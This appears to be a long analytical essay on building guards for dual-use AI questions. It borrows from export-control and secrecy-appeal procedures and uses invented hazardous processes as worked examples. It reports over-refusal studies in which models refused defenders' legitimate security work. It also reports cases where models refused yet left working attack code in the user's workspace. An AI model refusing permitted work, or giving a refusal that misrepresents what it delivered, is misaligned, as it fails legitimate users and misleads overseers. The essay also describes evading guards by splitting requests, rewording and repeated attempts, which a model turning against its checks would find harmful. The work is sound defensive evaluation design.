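Whether human review is practical depends on the base rate. If a reviewer needs five minutes per flag, the first judge's 5,095 flags would take about 425 hours of work for every 10 million questions. The 190 flags left after the second judge would take about 16 hours. Few users will wait for a reviewer before getting a reply about glazes, so review is more useful for decisions about accounts, appeals, and specialist requests where a day's delay does little harm.

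### What the information is and who wants it

None of these responses depends on who is asking. Under export control, a drawing of a listed machine falls under the same entry whether it is going to a university or an arms dealer, and the recipient affects only the licensing decision.

The Bureau of Industry and Security gives exporters a list of "red flags" to look for in a buyer. For example, the buyer may be reluctant to discuss what the product is for, order a product that doesn't fit its line of business, turn down routine installation or training, or name a freight forwarder as the final destination. An exporter who notices a red flag has to look into it before shipping, and can't escape responsibility by avoiding awkward facts. Without red flags, the exporter can generally rely on what the buyer says.

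A developer can copy this separation. The guard labels a question as seeking the fifth step no matter who sends it, and another part of the system decides whether that user may have the answer. An expert can then check the labels without knowing anything about the users. The separation also prevents a common training mistake, in which a classifier learns that the fifth step is harmless because a vetted inspector's questions about it were approved.

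The red flags themselves are harder to copy. A supposed potter who ignores the safe storage limit and keeps asking how to speed up the change does resemble a buyer who turns down training. But a guard sees mostly what the user types, and attackers can easily fabricate such context (Wybitul, 2025, *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*). "I'm a safety inspector" should therefore count for very little unless somebody has checked it, while an admission that the user wants the dangerous form should count for a lot, because few people would invent one.

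### Verified access

Wybitul proposes replacing such claims with checks made outside the conversation. Experts divide a subject into categories by risk, and the developer chooses a check for each. In the biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, laboratory protocols for editing genes require proof of identity, and questions about the surface proteins of viruses require a biosafety certificate. When a model's output falls into a category the user has no access to, the system refuses and explains which check would unlock it. In borderline cases, the system could log the exchange and review the model's answer before the user sees it.

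If the developer asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, legitimate users gain an option and lose nothing. The checks must be strict enough to stop most attackers, or safety suffers. Asking for verification before answers that everyone can get today is harder to justify. Wybitul favours this for pathogen biology because it would stop people from splitting a hazardous request into ordinary-looking questions, and estimates that a check on every pathogen question would affect 0.85% of queries. That is 85,000 of the 10 million questions in the earlier example, or 17 times as many as the first judge's false flags. The difference in interruptions would be smaller, because someone who verifies once won't be interrupted every time. Wybitul didn't test the proposal.

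Anthropic already runs programmes like this. For earlier models, it manually vetted users who wanted access without certain classifiers, checking whether their organisation was legitimate, complied with Anthropic's policies and protected information well. Its Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, gives approved users a version of Mythos with safeguards meant for professional research, and keeps the other safeguards in place. In September, only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic planned to extend access to others in the US and abroad.

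Checks on organisations disadvantage people who work alone or in small companies. A university laboratory has a biosafety committee and a security office. A three-person company may have neither, and a retired chemist studying corvane poisoning in potteries has only a name and a list of publications. An identity check costs under two dollars per user, according to Wybitul, but preparing evidence of good security could take a small laboratory weeks. Some countries don't issue the certificates a developer might ask for. Wybitul suggests working with regional authorities and approving such people by hand in the meantime, which is fair but expensive.

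Verification also creates a record linking a person's real name to their questions. That record could leak, or a government could demand it. A researcher working on a disease that a government would prefer not to discuss may reasonably decide not to apply.

The checks are also weakest against some of the people Anthropic worries about most. It restricts biology partly because of state weapons programmes and skilled groups that disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Such groups can produce a laboratory, a letterhead and a security policy more easily than the retired chemist can. Verified access is better at stopping impulsive individuals and leaving a trail for investigators. Approved accounts are also worth stealing, and Anthropic pays outside firms to watch black markets for leaked credentials.

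Approval should therefore cover particular categories for a particular project and should expire. For corvane, a verified inspector could get detailed help with contaminated powder and the early signs of the change, but the developer would still withhold the settings for the fourth and fifth steps from nearly everyone, because few legitimate jobs require them. The retired chemist could get the same help as the inspector if a university or professional society vouched for the project, with the developer paying for the check. Some independent researchers will find no sponsor and will get only the general explanation, and a developer should count that loss as part of C when it sets the threshold.

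## Resolving disputed classifications

Suppose a potter asks how hot to dry a damp sack of corvane and the guard blocks the question. The potter may object that the guard misclassified it, because drying is on the list of open tasks. A chemist blocked over the fifth step may agree that the guard classified the question correctly but argue that the step is now in every textbook and shouldn't be withheld. A reviewer can settle the potter's complaint by reading the specification, but settling the chemist's might require changing it. American officials have handled both kinds of dispute for decades in export control and secrecy classification, where they have been slow to resolve them.

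### Asking the State Department for a ruling

An exporter who can't tell whether the arms export rules cover an item can ask the State Department for a commodity jurisdiction determination, the kind of ruling Karn sought for the encryption disk. According to eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction determination requests*, as of August 2026, the applicant files an electronic form and doesn't have to register with the department first. The lawyer Glynn (2024) explains in *Commodity Jurisdiction* that either the exporter or the manufacturer may apply, but anyone other than the manufacturer needs the manufacturer's letter of authorisation.

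The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls decides each case after consulting the Defense and Commerce departments, and sometimes other agencies and industry. It considers:

- the item's form and fit, meaning its shape and materials and how it connects to other things
- its function and how well it performs
- what the applicant supplies about it, including the history of its design, development and use

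As Glynn points out, a buyer's intended use of the item is not by itself a factor in the ruling. This keeps the ruling separate from the licensing decision.

The Directorate must give a preliminary response within 10 working days of a complete request. If it hasn't reached a final decision after 45 days, the applicant can ask in writing for faster handling, but the rule sets no deadline for it. An applicant who disagrees with the ruling can appeal to a Deputy Assistant Secretary of State, who must answer in writing within 30 days, and then to the Assistant Secretary for Political-Military Affairs, who has no deadline. All of these officials work for the State Department, even when the dispute is about whether the department has jurisdiction over the item.

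Glynn advises exporters to treat the item as arms-controlled until the ruling arrives. Even a favourable ruling doesn't permit the export. It only identifies which department issues the licence, according to *What is a Commodity Jurisdiction request*, a guide from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

BIS has its own, narrower classification procedure. The applicant describes up to six items and, for each, either proposes an entry on the Commerce Control List and explains the choice or explains why they could not choose one. BIS then names the correct entry, down to the paragraph, or replies that no entry describes the item. It does not decide whether Commerce has jurisdiction over the item, and the exporter may not cite BIS's answer as evidence that it does. An exporter can therefore have an official classification for an item that the State Department controls.

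Under the same regulation, AI developers can ask BIS to confirm that a model falls outside one export entry because training it took less computation than matching the best published model would take. This provision concerns exports of the model itself, so it does not help a blocked user. It came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has announced it will not enforce and plans to rescind, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

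### Late answers and wrong ones

The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office, examined both procedures in *Export Controls* (2002). The report is old, but it is still the most detailed public account of how the procedures work in practice.

| | Commerce classifications | State jurisdiction rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions examined | 12,457 | 802 |
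| Time allowed | 14 days | 95 days |
| Median time taken | 39 days | 118 days |
| Share on time | 13% | 38% |

A deadline evidently does little if the people who have to meet it have more urgent work. Officials at Commerce, and those at Defense and Commerce who advised on State's rulings, said the delays were mainly because they had few staff and licence applications came first. For a time, a single official at the Defense Department administered its side of the jurisdiction process.

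Commerce was also supposed to consult State and Defense about items with military origins, but it referred only 40 of its 12,457 requests. The three departments agreed that 12 of the 40 belonged to State and 9 to Commerce. Another 18 needed a jurisdiction ruling, and one company withdrew its request. Those 40 were probably among the most doubtful requests, so the proportions can't be applied to the rest. However, GAO found about 250 more requests that seemed to meet Commerce's own criteria for referral. GAO also found several items that Commerce had wrongly classified as its own, including equipment for analysing missile flight tests. Commerce denied having misclassified anything.

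One of the errors came to light by luck, when a company's competitor complained. Commerce had classified the company's explosive detectors as exportable to most countries without a licence, while the competitor was selling the same devices under State Department licences, which took longer to get. After the complaint, State ruled that the detectors were under its control. The company had no reason to question a classification that suited it, and about two-thirds of Commerce's classifications were for items that rarely needed a licence, so a later check was unlikely to catch a mistake.

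Appeals against an AI's decisions would mostly reveal false refusals. A user who is wrongly refused will complain, but one who is mistakenly given withheld information will say nothing. A developer that learns only from appeals will make its classifier steadily more permissive, so reviewers also need to check a sample of the questions the classifier allowed.

When Commerce and Defense both advised State on who should control an item, they disagreed 35% of the time. This is partly because applicants send in the hard cases, and partly because the departments have different priorities. Commerce weighs trade against security, while State and Defense put security first. Still, the rate is high for experts looking at the same item, which suggests that a developer shouldn't let a single reviewer settle a close case.

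The delays hurt companies. One told GAO that it waited more than a year for a ruling and couldn't compete for a large contract in China in the meantime. State eventually ruled that Commerce controlled the item, as it did in 36% of cases. Officials from two companies said the delays had made them reluctant to ask again. State also put 33 requests about space equipment on hold because of a wider dispute with Commerce, most of them since 1999. Meanwhile, some companies exported such equipment under State's rules and another did so under Commerce's.

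As a remedy, the guidance directed State to issue an initial ruling by day 55 whether or not the other departments had replied. The ruling became final unless they objected within five days. Officials at both departments said an initial ruling made the case a priority for them. But State preferred to wait for their advice, and few of the files GAO examined contained any record of an initial ruling.

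Things seem to have improved since then. Glynn puts the usual wait for a jurisdiction ruling at 45–55 business days, or nine to eleven weeks, compared with a median of about seventeen weeks in the GAO figures, though his number is one lawyer's estimate and not an audit. Only about 300 applicants a year file the form, and each spends around four hours on it, according to PolicyRisk's *State Notifies Congress of Pending Defense Export Licenses*. Commerce also has to consult more when a company wants confirmation that a slightly modified part is not "specially designed" for a controlled product, because BIS can give it only if State and Defense agree.

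### Challenging a secret

People can dispute a document's secrecy classification in two ways. An authorised holder of the document can challenge its classification from inside the government. Anyone else can ask an agency to review the document for release, a process called mandatory declassification review. In both cases, appeals eventually go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP).

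President Clinton created the panel in 1995. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, its members are senior officials from the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, the National Security Advisor's staff, the National Archives, and the State, Defense and Justice departments. The CIA gets a temporary seat when the panel considers CIA information. The panel can overrule the agency that made the decision, and the agency can then appeal only to the President.

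The panel often overrules agencies. The figures below for the early years come from ISOO, which supplies the panel's staff. FAS's *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions* covers a longer period that includes those years, and ISCAP (2019) covers 2018 and 2019. The remaining figures come from ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

| Period | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Kept secret | Share released further |
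|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1996 to September 1999 | 151 | 82 | 44 | 25 | 83% |
| Longer count from May 1996 | 1,195 | 291 | 477 | 427 | 64% |
| Fiscal year 2018 | 145 | 55 | 57 | 33 | 77% |
| Fiscal year 2019 | 88 | 22 | 25 | 41 | 53% |
| Fiscal year 2024 | 33 | 20 | 6 | 7 | 79% |

Appeal results are weak evidence that agencies get most classifications wrong, because people appeal when they expect to win, a partial release may be only a few lines, and one large appeal can dominate a year. In 2024, 18 of the 33 documents came from a single appeal about Iraq. Many of the documents are also decades old. A 1961 paper on Laos may have been rightly classified at first and become harmless long before the panel released it in 2024. In that case, the official's only mistake was to leave it secret for so long.

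Few challenges from inside the government reach the panel. In 2024 it decided one from someone at the National Security Agency. It upheld the classification but told the agency to mark more exactly which portions were secret. A reviewer of AI refusals could similarly agree that one detail in an answer is deliberately withheld knowledge and release the rest.

The panel is slow. ISCAP had 221 appeals waiting in 2010, 1,286 in 2019 and about 1,200 in 2024. In 2024 it decided 14 and closed another 44 without a decision, because the applicant had withdrawn or the appeal didn't qualify. At that rate it would need about 20 years to clear the backlog, even if nobody filed another appeal. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) criticizes the panel for not taking appeals in the order they arrive, which leaves people with little idea when they will get an answer. It also recommends that agencies treat the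 panel's decisions as binding precedents.

That recommendation became policy in August 2026. Under new procedures from ISOO (2026), agencies must apply the panel's decisions to similar information and update their classification guides to match. People with a pending case can cite an earlier decision they think covers it. The panel will also look for cases whose outcome could settle several others, which is probably the only way to get through 1,200 appeals.

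The rest of the reform is less convincing. More than half of the backlog exists because agencies missed their deadlines, according to ISOO. The panel can now send such a case back, which gives an agency that failed to answer within a year another year, plus 30 days for the notice to arrive. The procedures include no penalty for missing the second deadline.

Precedents also depend on good guides. ISOO inspected nine classification guides in 2024 and found only one without defects. Three gave no specific reasons for classifying information or left too much to the reader's judgement, two didn't give a classification level for each element, and one lacked proper declassification dates. An AI developer's specification could easily have the same gaps. A reviewer who doesn't know why an element is on the list can't tell whether the reason still holds.

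### A ruling in a desk drawer

In 2007 Doli Pulungan tried to buy 100 Leupold riflescopes in the United States and ship them secretly to Indonesia. The Munitions List covers riflescopes "manufactured to military specifications". The State Department had told the manufacturer in 2003 that this model qualified, but it hadn't told the public. At Pulungan's trial an official reported the department's conclusion but would not say what the specifications were or how the scope met them. The judge instructed the jury to accept the conclusion as law, and Pulungan got four years in prison.

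In *United States of America v. Doli Syarief Pulungan* (Easterbrook, 2009), an appeals court reversed the conviction. The government had conceded that it had to prove Pulungan knew the scopes needed a licence, and it couldn't. Pulungan had hidden the shipment because he mistakenly believed Indonesia was still under an embargo, which had ended two years earlier.

The opinion is better known for its comments on the hidden ruling. A federal law bars courts from reviewing the designation of items as defence articles, and the prosecutor argued that this protected the ruling on the scope from review. Easterbrook replied that the bar covers only designations made "in regulations", which people can read, and compared taking an unpublished ruling out of a desk drawer for a trial to the methods of totalitarian governments. The government therefore had to prove that the scope met the description. It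 didn't necessarily have to do so in open court, because Congress has created procedures for handling secret evidence in criminal cases.

Easterbrook also suggested that the department keep its general description of military riflescopes and add the name of every scope it has tested and found to be covered. The list could never be complete, because manufacturers keep changing their models. An AI developer would do better to publish the questions that reviewers have cleared, such as how to dry a damp sack, and keep the withheld elements in the restricted annex.

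The bar on review is still wide. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued to stop the transfer of control over 3D-printed gun files to the Commerce Department. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), Nelson held for the majority that Congress had barred review of removals from the list as well as additions, and that a separate law made Commerce's side of the transfer unreviewable. Whaley dissented because this let the new system escape oversight. So a defendant can argue in court that a particular riflescope doesn't fit the list's description, but nobody can ask the court whether the description belongs on the list.

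If a developer allowed appeals only about the meaning of questions, the potter would have a remedy, but the chemist, who thinks the list itself is out of date, would not. According to a 2025 State Department notice, the department does at least use jurisdiction requests to find entries on its own list that need changing.

### When research becomes technical data

J. Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project to develop plasma actuators for military drones. These actuators use ionised gas to influence airflow over a wing. Graduate students from China and Iran had access to a test device, and Roth took project data to China in 2006, according to midpage's *United States v. Roth*. A jury convicted him of exporting defence articles without a licence.

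Roth argued on appeal that the data weren't yet technical data because the next phase involved tests on commercial aircraft. The court disagreed in January 2011 because the final objective was to put the actuators on military drones (FindLaw, *US v. Roth*, 2011). The court also held that a conviction required Roth to know only that the conduct was unlawful, not that the items were on the Munitions List.

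Burns (2011), in *Sixth Circuit Dismisses Professor Roth's Appeal*, notes that the court relied on the Pulungan decision for its authority to decide whether an item fits a category. An export specialist commenting on the post found the result alarming because the court never considered the factors in the State Department's procedure, which neither side had raised. Another commenter, who claimed to be a colleague convicted in the same affair, asked whether someone doesn't eventually consider every new technology for military use.

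That objection is serious if "eventually" is enough, but weaker against a project whose contract already names a military drone. Suppose a user who wants the dangerous form of corvane asks how to practise the fourth step on flour first. The guard should block the question even though flour is harmless, because the trial is a stage of the same project. But a baker who heats flour in much the same way has no such project, and the guard shouldn't invent one because somebody could later use the technique on corvane.

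### An appeal route for blocked users

The main difference between an exporter and the potter is how long each can wait. An exporter can plan around a ten-week wait, but by then a potter with a wet sack will have thrown it away or dried it by guesswork. An appeal therefore has to produce something useful at once, and a slower review will mostly benefit the next potter who asks.

Here is one way to divide the work for corvane. The suggested times don't come from any export or secrecy rule.

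| The user's objection | Who decides | How soon | What changes if the user is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You misread my question" | A second guard built differently from the first, then a trained reviewer | Seconds, then two working days | The user gets the answer, and the question becomes a test case for the guard |
| "This shouldn't be on the list" | Experts who didn't write the entry | 30 days | The specification changes for everyone |
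| "I need this for my work" | Staff who run verified access | Days or weeks | This user gets the answer, and the label stays |

AI companies have developed the option in the last row furthest, through verified-access programmes like those of Anthropic and OpenAI. These help people who can prove who they are, but they don't correct wrong labels, and a potter shouldn't need a background check to ask about drying. Anthropic did correct many labels at once when it repaired Fable 5's biology classifier, eight weeks after the first complaints, though a general repair is not a ruling on any particular question.

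The appeal form should be short. Under the appeals panel's rules, a person challenging a classification must leave secret information out of the initial letter, and the panel's staff get it from the agency. A developer that keeps records could similarly attach the blocked exchange to the appeal, so the user doesn't have to resend hazardous material.

The reviewer should write down which element the question touched, or why it touched none. Published jurisdiction rulings omit such reasons and give little more than the product, its maker, a line of description and the result. Glynn warns that this lack of detail may make them of little use to other companies. They also bind another company only if it exports exactly the same product. Users almost never type exactly the same question, so a precedent without a reason is nearly useless for a guard. With reasons, the developer can run every past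 case through each new version of the guard and see which verdicts have changed.

Deadlines need a rule for what happens when they pass. For elements that could do limited harm, the State Department's neglected five-day rule is a good model, and a block should lapse if no expert defends it within 30 days. Letting a block lapse would be reckless for the fourth step of a treatment that could kill thousands. In that case the block should stand, and the overdue case should go to a named senior person. Expiry dates can work the same way. A minor element drops off the list unless somebody renews it, while a deadly one stays on the list and is reviewed when its date arrives.

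Openness is the hardest part to copy, because a user can use an accurate appeal process to find out which questions touch withheld elements. Suppose the guard blocks twelve of a user's questions about corvane, and only two of them touch withheld elements. The user can't tell those two from the ten false refusals, so each question has a 2 in 12 chance, about 17%, of being one of them. If the user appeals all twelve and reviewers correctly clear ten, the user knows which two touch withheld elements.

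A developer can reduce what appeals reveal by limiting how many related appeals one account can make, and by clearing harmless questions in batches when it updates the guard. Published precedents should cover only permitted questions and describe whole tasks, such as "rescuing damp powder", so that nobody can work out the withheld steps by elimination. For the most dangerous subjects, the developer might confirm only that a reviewer has looked at the case. With these limits, users with a fair complaint may wait longer or never learn the result.

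That is uncomfortably close to the ruling in the desk drawer. But Pulungan faced four years in prison, while a potter whose question is blocked can look in a handbook. The more a decision can hurt someone, the more fully it should be explained to them, so a developer should give a much fuller explanation when it closes an account or reports a user to the police than when it declines to give a temperature. If it can't explain without revealing the annex, it could give an outside expert confidential access to the annex and the power to overrule the block.

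## The full procedure applied to an invented case

To run all the tests together, we need a case with more parts than the corvane treatment. Suppose furniture restorers use a wax called ostrin, and a process with eight steps, A to H, turns it into something harmful. Steps A, B, C, E, F and H are in restorers' textbooks because those six steps alone make an ordinary polish. Nobody has published a reliable account of D or G, and the developer withholds both. Anyone who leaves out either step ends up with polish.

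### Eight checks in order

The guard takes each question through these checks:

1. Does the question touch the harmful product or any step towards it? If not, the model answers.
2. Is it only about general science? If so, the model answers.
3. Is the information public, and how easily can a person find it? Experts have already graded each step, so the guard only looks up the grade. A good grade clears the fact itself, but the question still has to pass the next check.
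4. Does it ask for a keystone element (here D or G), or ask the model to select, order or correct open steps so that they lead to the harmful product? Either is grounds for a block.
5. What would the answer add to what this user has already received?
6. Who is asking, and for what? A stated harmful purpose is enough for a block. A verified role can unlock some answers, but an unverified one counts for little.
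7. Which response follows: a full answer, a general explanation or a refusal? This depends on the threshold for the subject.
8. Who reviews a dispute? A second guard and then a trained reviewer deal with a misread question. Experts who didn't write the entry deal with a complaint about the list.

The guard clears most questions at check 1 or 2, so the procedure usually takes little work. A stated harmful purpose is an exception to the order of the checks. It blocks even a question that would otherwise be cleared early, so the guard has to watch for one from the start. The guard should also record which check decided each verdict so that a reviewer can tell where a mistake came from.

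### Seven questions

| Question | Deciding check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| What is ostrin? | 1 | Answer |
| How warm should the wax be for step C? | 3 | Answer |
| What happens in step D? | 4 | Refuse |
| I have six steps for the harmful form. What order do they go in, and where are the gaps? | 4 | Refuse |
| My last batch crumbled. What did I do wrong? | 5 and 6 | Refuse, given what this user asked earlier |
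| I'm a safety officer. How can I tell whether someone in my workshop has been making the harmful form? | 4 | Disputed |
| Two memoirs of the 1931 fire at an ostrin works disagree about how long the foreman ran step D. Which is right? | 4 and 7 | General explanation |

The question about the definition of ostrin is easy to decide. The temperature for step C needs a little more thought, because C is part of the harmful process and its temperature is too specific to count as general science. The model can still give it, because it would only be repeating a number from every restorer's textbook, and that number doesn't help anyone with D or G. Step D is a keystone element, so the guard blocks the question about it whatever job the user claims to have.

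The ordering question mentions only open steps, and a restorer who wants to know their order to make polish should get an answer. But this user has named the harmful product and wants to know where the gaps are. Answering would show them where D and G belong, which would help them assemble the steps towards the withheld outcome.

The question about the crumbling batch contains nothing alarming and could easily be about polish. But if the same user asked the ordering question ten minutes earlier, the batch is probably an attempt at the harmful form, and naming the fault could reveal how D or G should go. If the user has no such history, the model can explain why polish crumbles. That explanation doesn't include D or G, so it reveals little even if the user is hiding something.

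Both memoirs the historian asks about are in libraries, but saying which one is right would confirm a setting for step D. The model can still describe the two authors, what the inquiry decided about blame and why the works never reopened. It should say that it won't settle the technical point. A historian writing about the cause of the fire is worse off without that answer, and the developer should count this when estimating the harm from false refusals.

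### Where two careful reviewers differ

Suppose the restricted annex records that a yellow crust in the pan shows that step D has worked. Two reviewers of the safety officer's question agree that detection is legitimate work, that the meaning of the crust isn't public, and that the officer hasn't proved anything about the job, but they disagree at check 4.

One reviewer would mention the crust because it is evidence left behind afterward, and anyone making the harmful form will see it in their own pan. The other replies that a maker who sees the crust doesn't know what it means and might throw away a good batch or carry on with a bad one. That reviewer therefore considers the sign of success as useful to a maker as a temperature.

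Part of this disagreement is factual. An expert could find out whether makers can easily tell in some other way that D has worked. If they can, mentioning the crust gives them little extra help. The rest of the disagreement is about how much help to makers the developer will accept in order to catch more of them. A chemist can't settle that, so the developer should decide it once and write the decision into the specification. Until then, the model can tell the officer that a laboratory can test a swab from the pans, and mention the crust only after verifying the officer's role.

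### How often experts disagree

Real experts often disagree like this. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, asked 18 experienced reviewers to assess up to four student projects each. On two projects, their risk ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. On average, two reviewers of the same project agreed on about 60% of the eight possible precautions, compared with the 50% expected if they had tossed coins. The experts' risk ratings varied at least as much as those of 49 students.

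These figures probably overstate how much reviewers ordinarily disagree. The reviewers worked alone, in 2021, and the researchers had chosen projects that were neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous. But a guard's reviewers will spend their time on the same kind of case.

A panel doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Two of eight experts would have stopped a project that used insects to carry protective viruses to crops. If a quarter of all experts think so, the chance that a panel of five includes none of them is:

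(1 − 2/8)⁵ = 24%

If one expert in eight would stop a project, the chance that nobody on the panel would stop it is 51%. Unanimous approval may therefore just reflect who was on the panel. Greene and colleagues suggest that reviewers reach a view privately before any discussion, and that the review form require them to state what harm they foresee and how it would happen. For ostrin, each reviewer would also write down the deciding check.

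A narrower question may help. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) had three security experts rate demonstrations of software flaws by how much work each would leave an attacker. A level 1 demonstration only triggers the flaw, and a level 4 demonstration is in effect a finished attack. Pairs of experts chose the same level 52.5% of the time, but 82.4% of the time their ratings fell on the same side of the researchers' boundary between safe and risky, which lies between levels 2 and 3. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.615 on the full scale, just under the 0.667 that Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) give in *RefusalBench* as the recommended minimum for even tentative conclusions.

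### Working out kappa

Raw agreement flatters reviewers when most questions are harmless, because they can agree often by allowing nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two reviewers label 200 questions about ostrin:

| | Reviewer 2 blocks | Reviewer 2 allows |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 blocks | 14 | 6 |
| Reviewer 1 allows | 10 | 170 |

They agree on 184 of the 200, or 92%. Reviewer 1 blocks 10% of the questions and Reviewer 2 blocks 12%. If each chose at random at those rates, they would still agree this often:

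0.10 × 0.12 + 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.804

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

(0.92 − 0.804) ÷ (1 − 0.804) = 0.59

That is much less impressive than 92%. Of the 30 questions that at least one reviewer would block, they agree on only 14.

Published figures show the same effect. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), two people agreed on 90.5% of 200 responses about whether a model had refused, with a kappa of 0.81. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), two people agreed on 90.8% of 240 texts about whether a narrative overstated someone's legal status, but kappa was only 0.558. The agreement expected by chance, calculated from these figures, is about 50% in the first case and 79% in the second.

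Reviewers' agreement with each other also affects how to read a guard's score. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), which dealt with medical questions, two AI judges agreed with individual experts at a kappa of 0.59 and 0.55, while pairs of experts agreed at 0.48. As the paper points out, the judges had matched a noisy panel rather than outperformed the experts. The experts' agreement also varied by subject, with an alpha of 0.75 on sepsis and 0.20 on immunology, so a developer should calculate agreement for each subject separately.

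Developers also have to decide what to do with questions that reviewers can't agree on. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) included a question in its set of 542 only if the expert reviewers reached consensus. That gives clean labels, but it would probably exclude a question like the safety officer's. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two cancer specialists labelled 50 cases, 30 of them chosen because AI systems had disagreed about them, and the researchers kept the specialists' disagreements as data. Developers need agreed questions to score a guard and disputed ones to find where the specification is unclear.

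### Matched pairs

The test set should pair each withheld question with a harmless one on the same subject, for example "How long does step D take?" with "How long does step C take?" If the withheld questions are longer or use more technical words, a guard can pass the test by using those differences. Weidener and colleagues checked for both differences in their 141 prompts, which come in 47 sets of three. Within each set, the task stays the same and only the biological target changes, for example from a human protein to a bacterial toxin.

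Those sets are good for measuring whether a model reacts to the target, but developers don't always want it to react. People also design proteins that bind to a toxin to develop antidotes. A guard that refuses whenever the toxin's name appears would still get an excellent score, so the ostrin pairs keep the name and change the request.

A common score for such pairs is Youden's J:

J = share of withheld questions blocked − share of harmless questions blocked

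J can give the opposite impression from the overall refusal rate. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, J in the RefusalBench test fell from 0.67 to 0.23, because refusals in the harmless group rose from 33.3% to 76.6% while both versions refused every prompt in the riskiest group. The overall refusal rate rose from 75.0% to 90.9%, which might look like better safety.

J can still look good when a system makes many false refusals. In one of Mahato's setups it was 0.615, although the system interfered with 29.8% of the harmless questions. The developer should report the share of harmless questions affected separately, along with which component made each refusal. In another of Mahato's tests J was 0.553, but the added guard contributed nothing to that score because the model's provider had already refused every risky prompt.

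The most useful harmless questions are close to the boundary, because Marshall and colleagues found that the strictest models' false refusals clustered there. The results also go out of date quickly. When they retested four models weeks later, one refused hazardous questions 28 percentage points more often, and two others refused them 15 and 12 points less often. A developer should therefore rerun its pairs after every update to the guard or the model.

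### Scoring whole sequences

Suppose the guard blocks 90% of questions about D and 90% of questions about G. Someone who asks once about each has a 1% chance of getting both. If they instead try five wordings of each question, and each try is independent, the chance of getting D is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and the chance of getting both is 17%. The guard's score on single questions is 90% in both cases, so we can't tell from that score whether it protects the process or gives it to a sixth of the people who persist.

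A sequence test for ostrin would start with a group of testers who have the textbooks but don't know D or G. Each tester asks the model as many questions as a real user could, spread over several conversations, and then writes out the whole process. A second group writes out the process using only the textbooks. An expert marks both groups' work against the annex. The difference between their scores measures how much the model's answers helped, including answers that looked harmless one at a time.

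The questions need care too, because if one reveals the harmful aim by itself, the guard can pass by spotting that question without combining the sequence. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) describes a test built from incomplete fragments whose harmful aim becomes fully clear only when a model combines them. It used a judge model to check each fragment for warning signs, since even an incomplete fragment can suggest harm.

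Researchers have already run a randomised trial, described by Marshall and colleagues, in which novices tried laboratory procedures relevant to virology with or without help from mid-2025 models. The help made no statistically significant difference overall, but so many people in both groups failed to finish that the trial could have missed a real effect.

Saebo and colleagues made a similar comparison with AI agents. The agents tried to build working attacks on software, with and without a demonstration of the flaw:

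| Agent | Level of demonstration | Attacks without it | Attacks with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 | 15 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 3 | 11 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 4 | 21 of 27 | 26 of 27 |

The difference between the last two columns is what the demonstrations added. The level 4 demonstrations added 11 attacks for DeepSeek but only 5 for MiMo, which could already manage most of them alone. The same answer helps some users more than others, as with the keys to the safe.

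The study also shows why a test should score what the user ends up with. In 12 cases, Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra refused after leaving working code in the user's workspace. A test that scored only the final verdict would count all 12 as successes.

### False refusals by profession

Averages can hide false refusals in one profession, just as they can in one subject. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from students defending computer systems in an official competition, so every refusal was a mistake. The models refused 12.2% of requests overall, but 43.8% of those about making systems more secure, 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, and none about reading logs.

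The models in that study date from 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the problem remains. In the *CyberDualEval* tests of November 2026, five of the seven models with unpublished weights refused every request for a demonstration, including all 157 that the experts had put at the two lower levels. Saebo and colleagues also report that in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Leading models refused to help Hugging Face with critical parts of its defence, so it switched to models it could run itself.

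For ostrin, the developer should collect real questions from restorers, safety officers and historians, and report the refusal rate for each group. The sample should include more questions from small professions than their share of traffic. If the guard refuses none of 20 questions from safety officers, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 questions with no refusals.

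### Signs that the procedure is failing

One sign is that verdicts depend on whether a question contains an alarming name. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 routine biology tasks and 46 tasks with a concealed hazard, such as a request to produce an unnamed protein that the attached file reveals to be a toxin. Nearly all of the 16 setups refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Setups that refused many of one kind also refused many of the other (correlation 0.91), which suggests that the same surface features triggered both. The developer can test for this with pairs of harmless questions that differ only in the name, like the corvane and cobalt questions. The developer can also move the name "ostrin" into an attachment in the withheld questions.

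Another sign is that verdicts change with wording. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) paraphrased texts and ran them through six guards. Paraphrasing reversed between 36% and 75% of confident "unsafe" verdicts, but fewer than 1% of confident "safe" ones. Layout can matter too. One guard that Mahato tested relied so much on numbered steps in the model's answer that ignoring the numbering changed 37.3% of its decisions.

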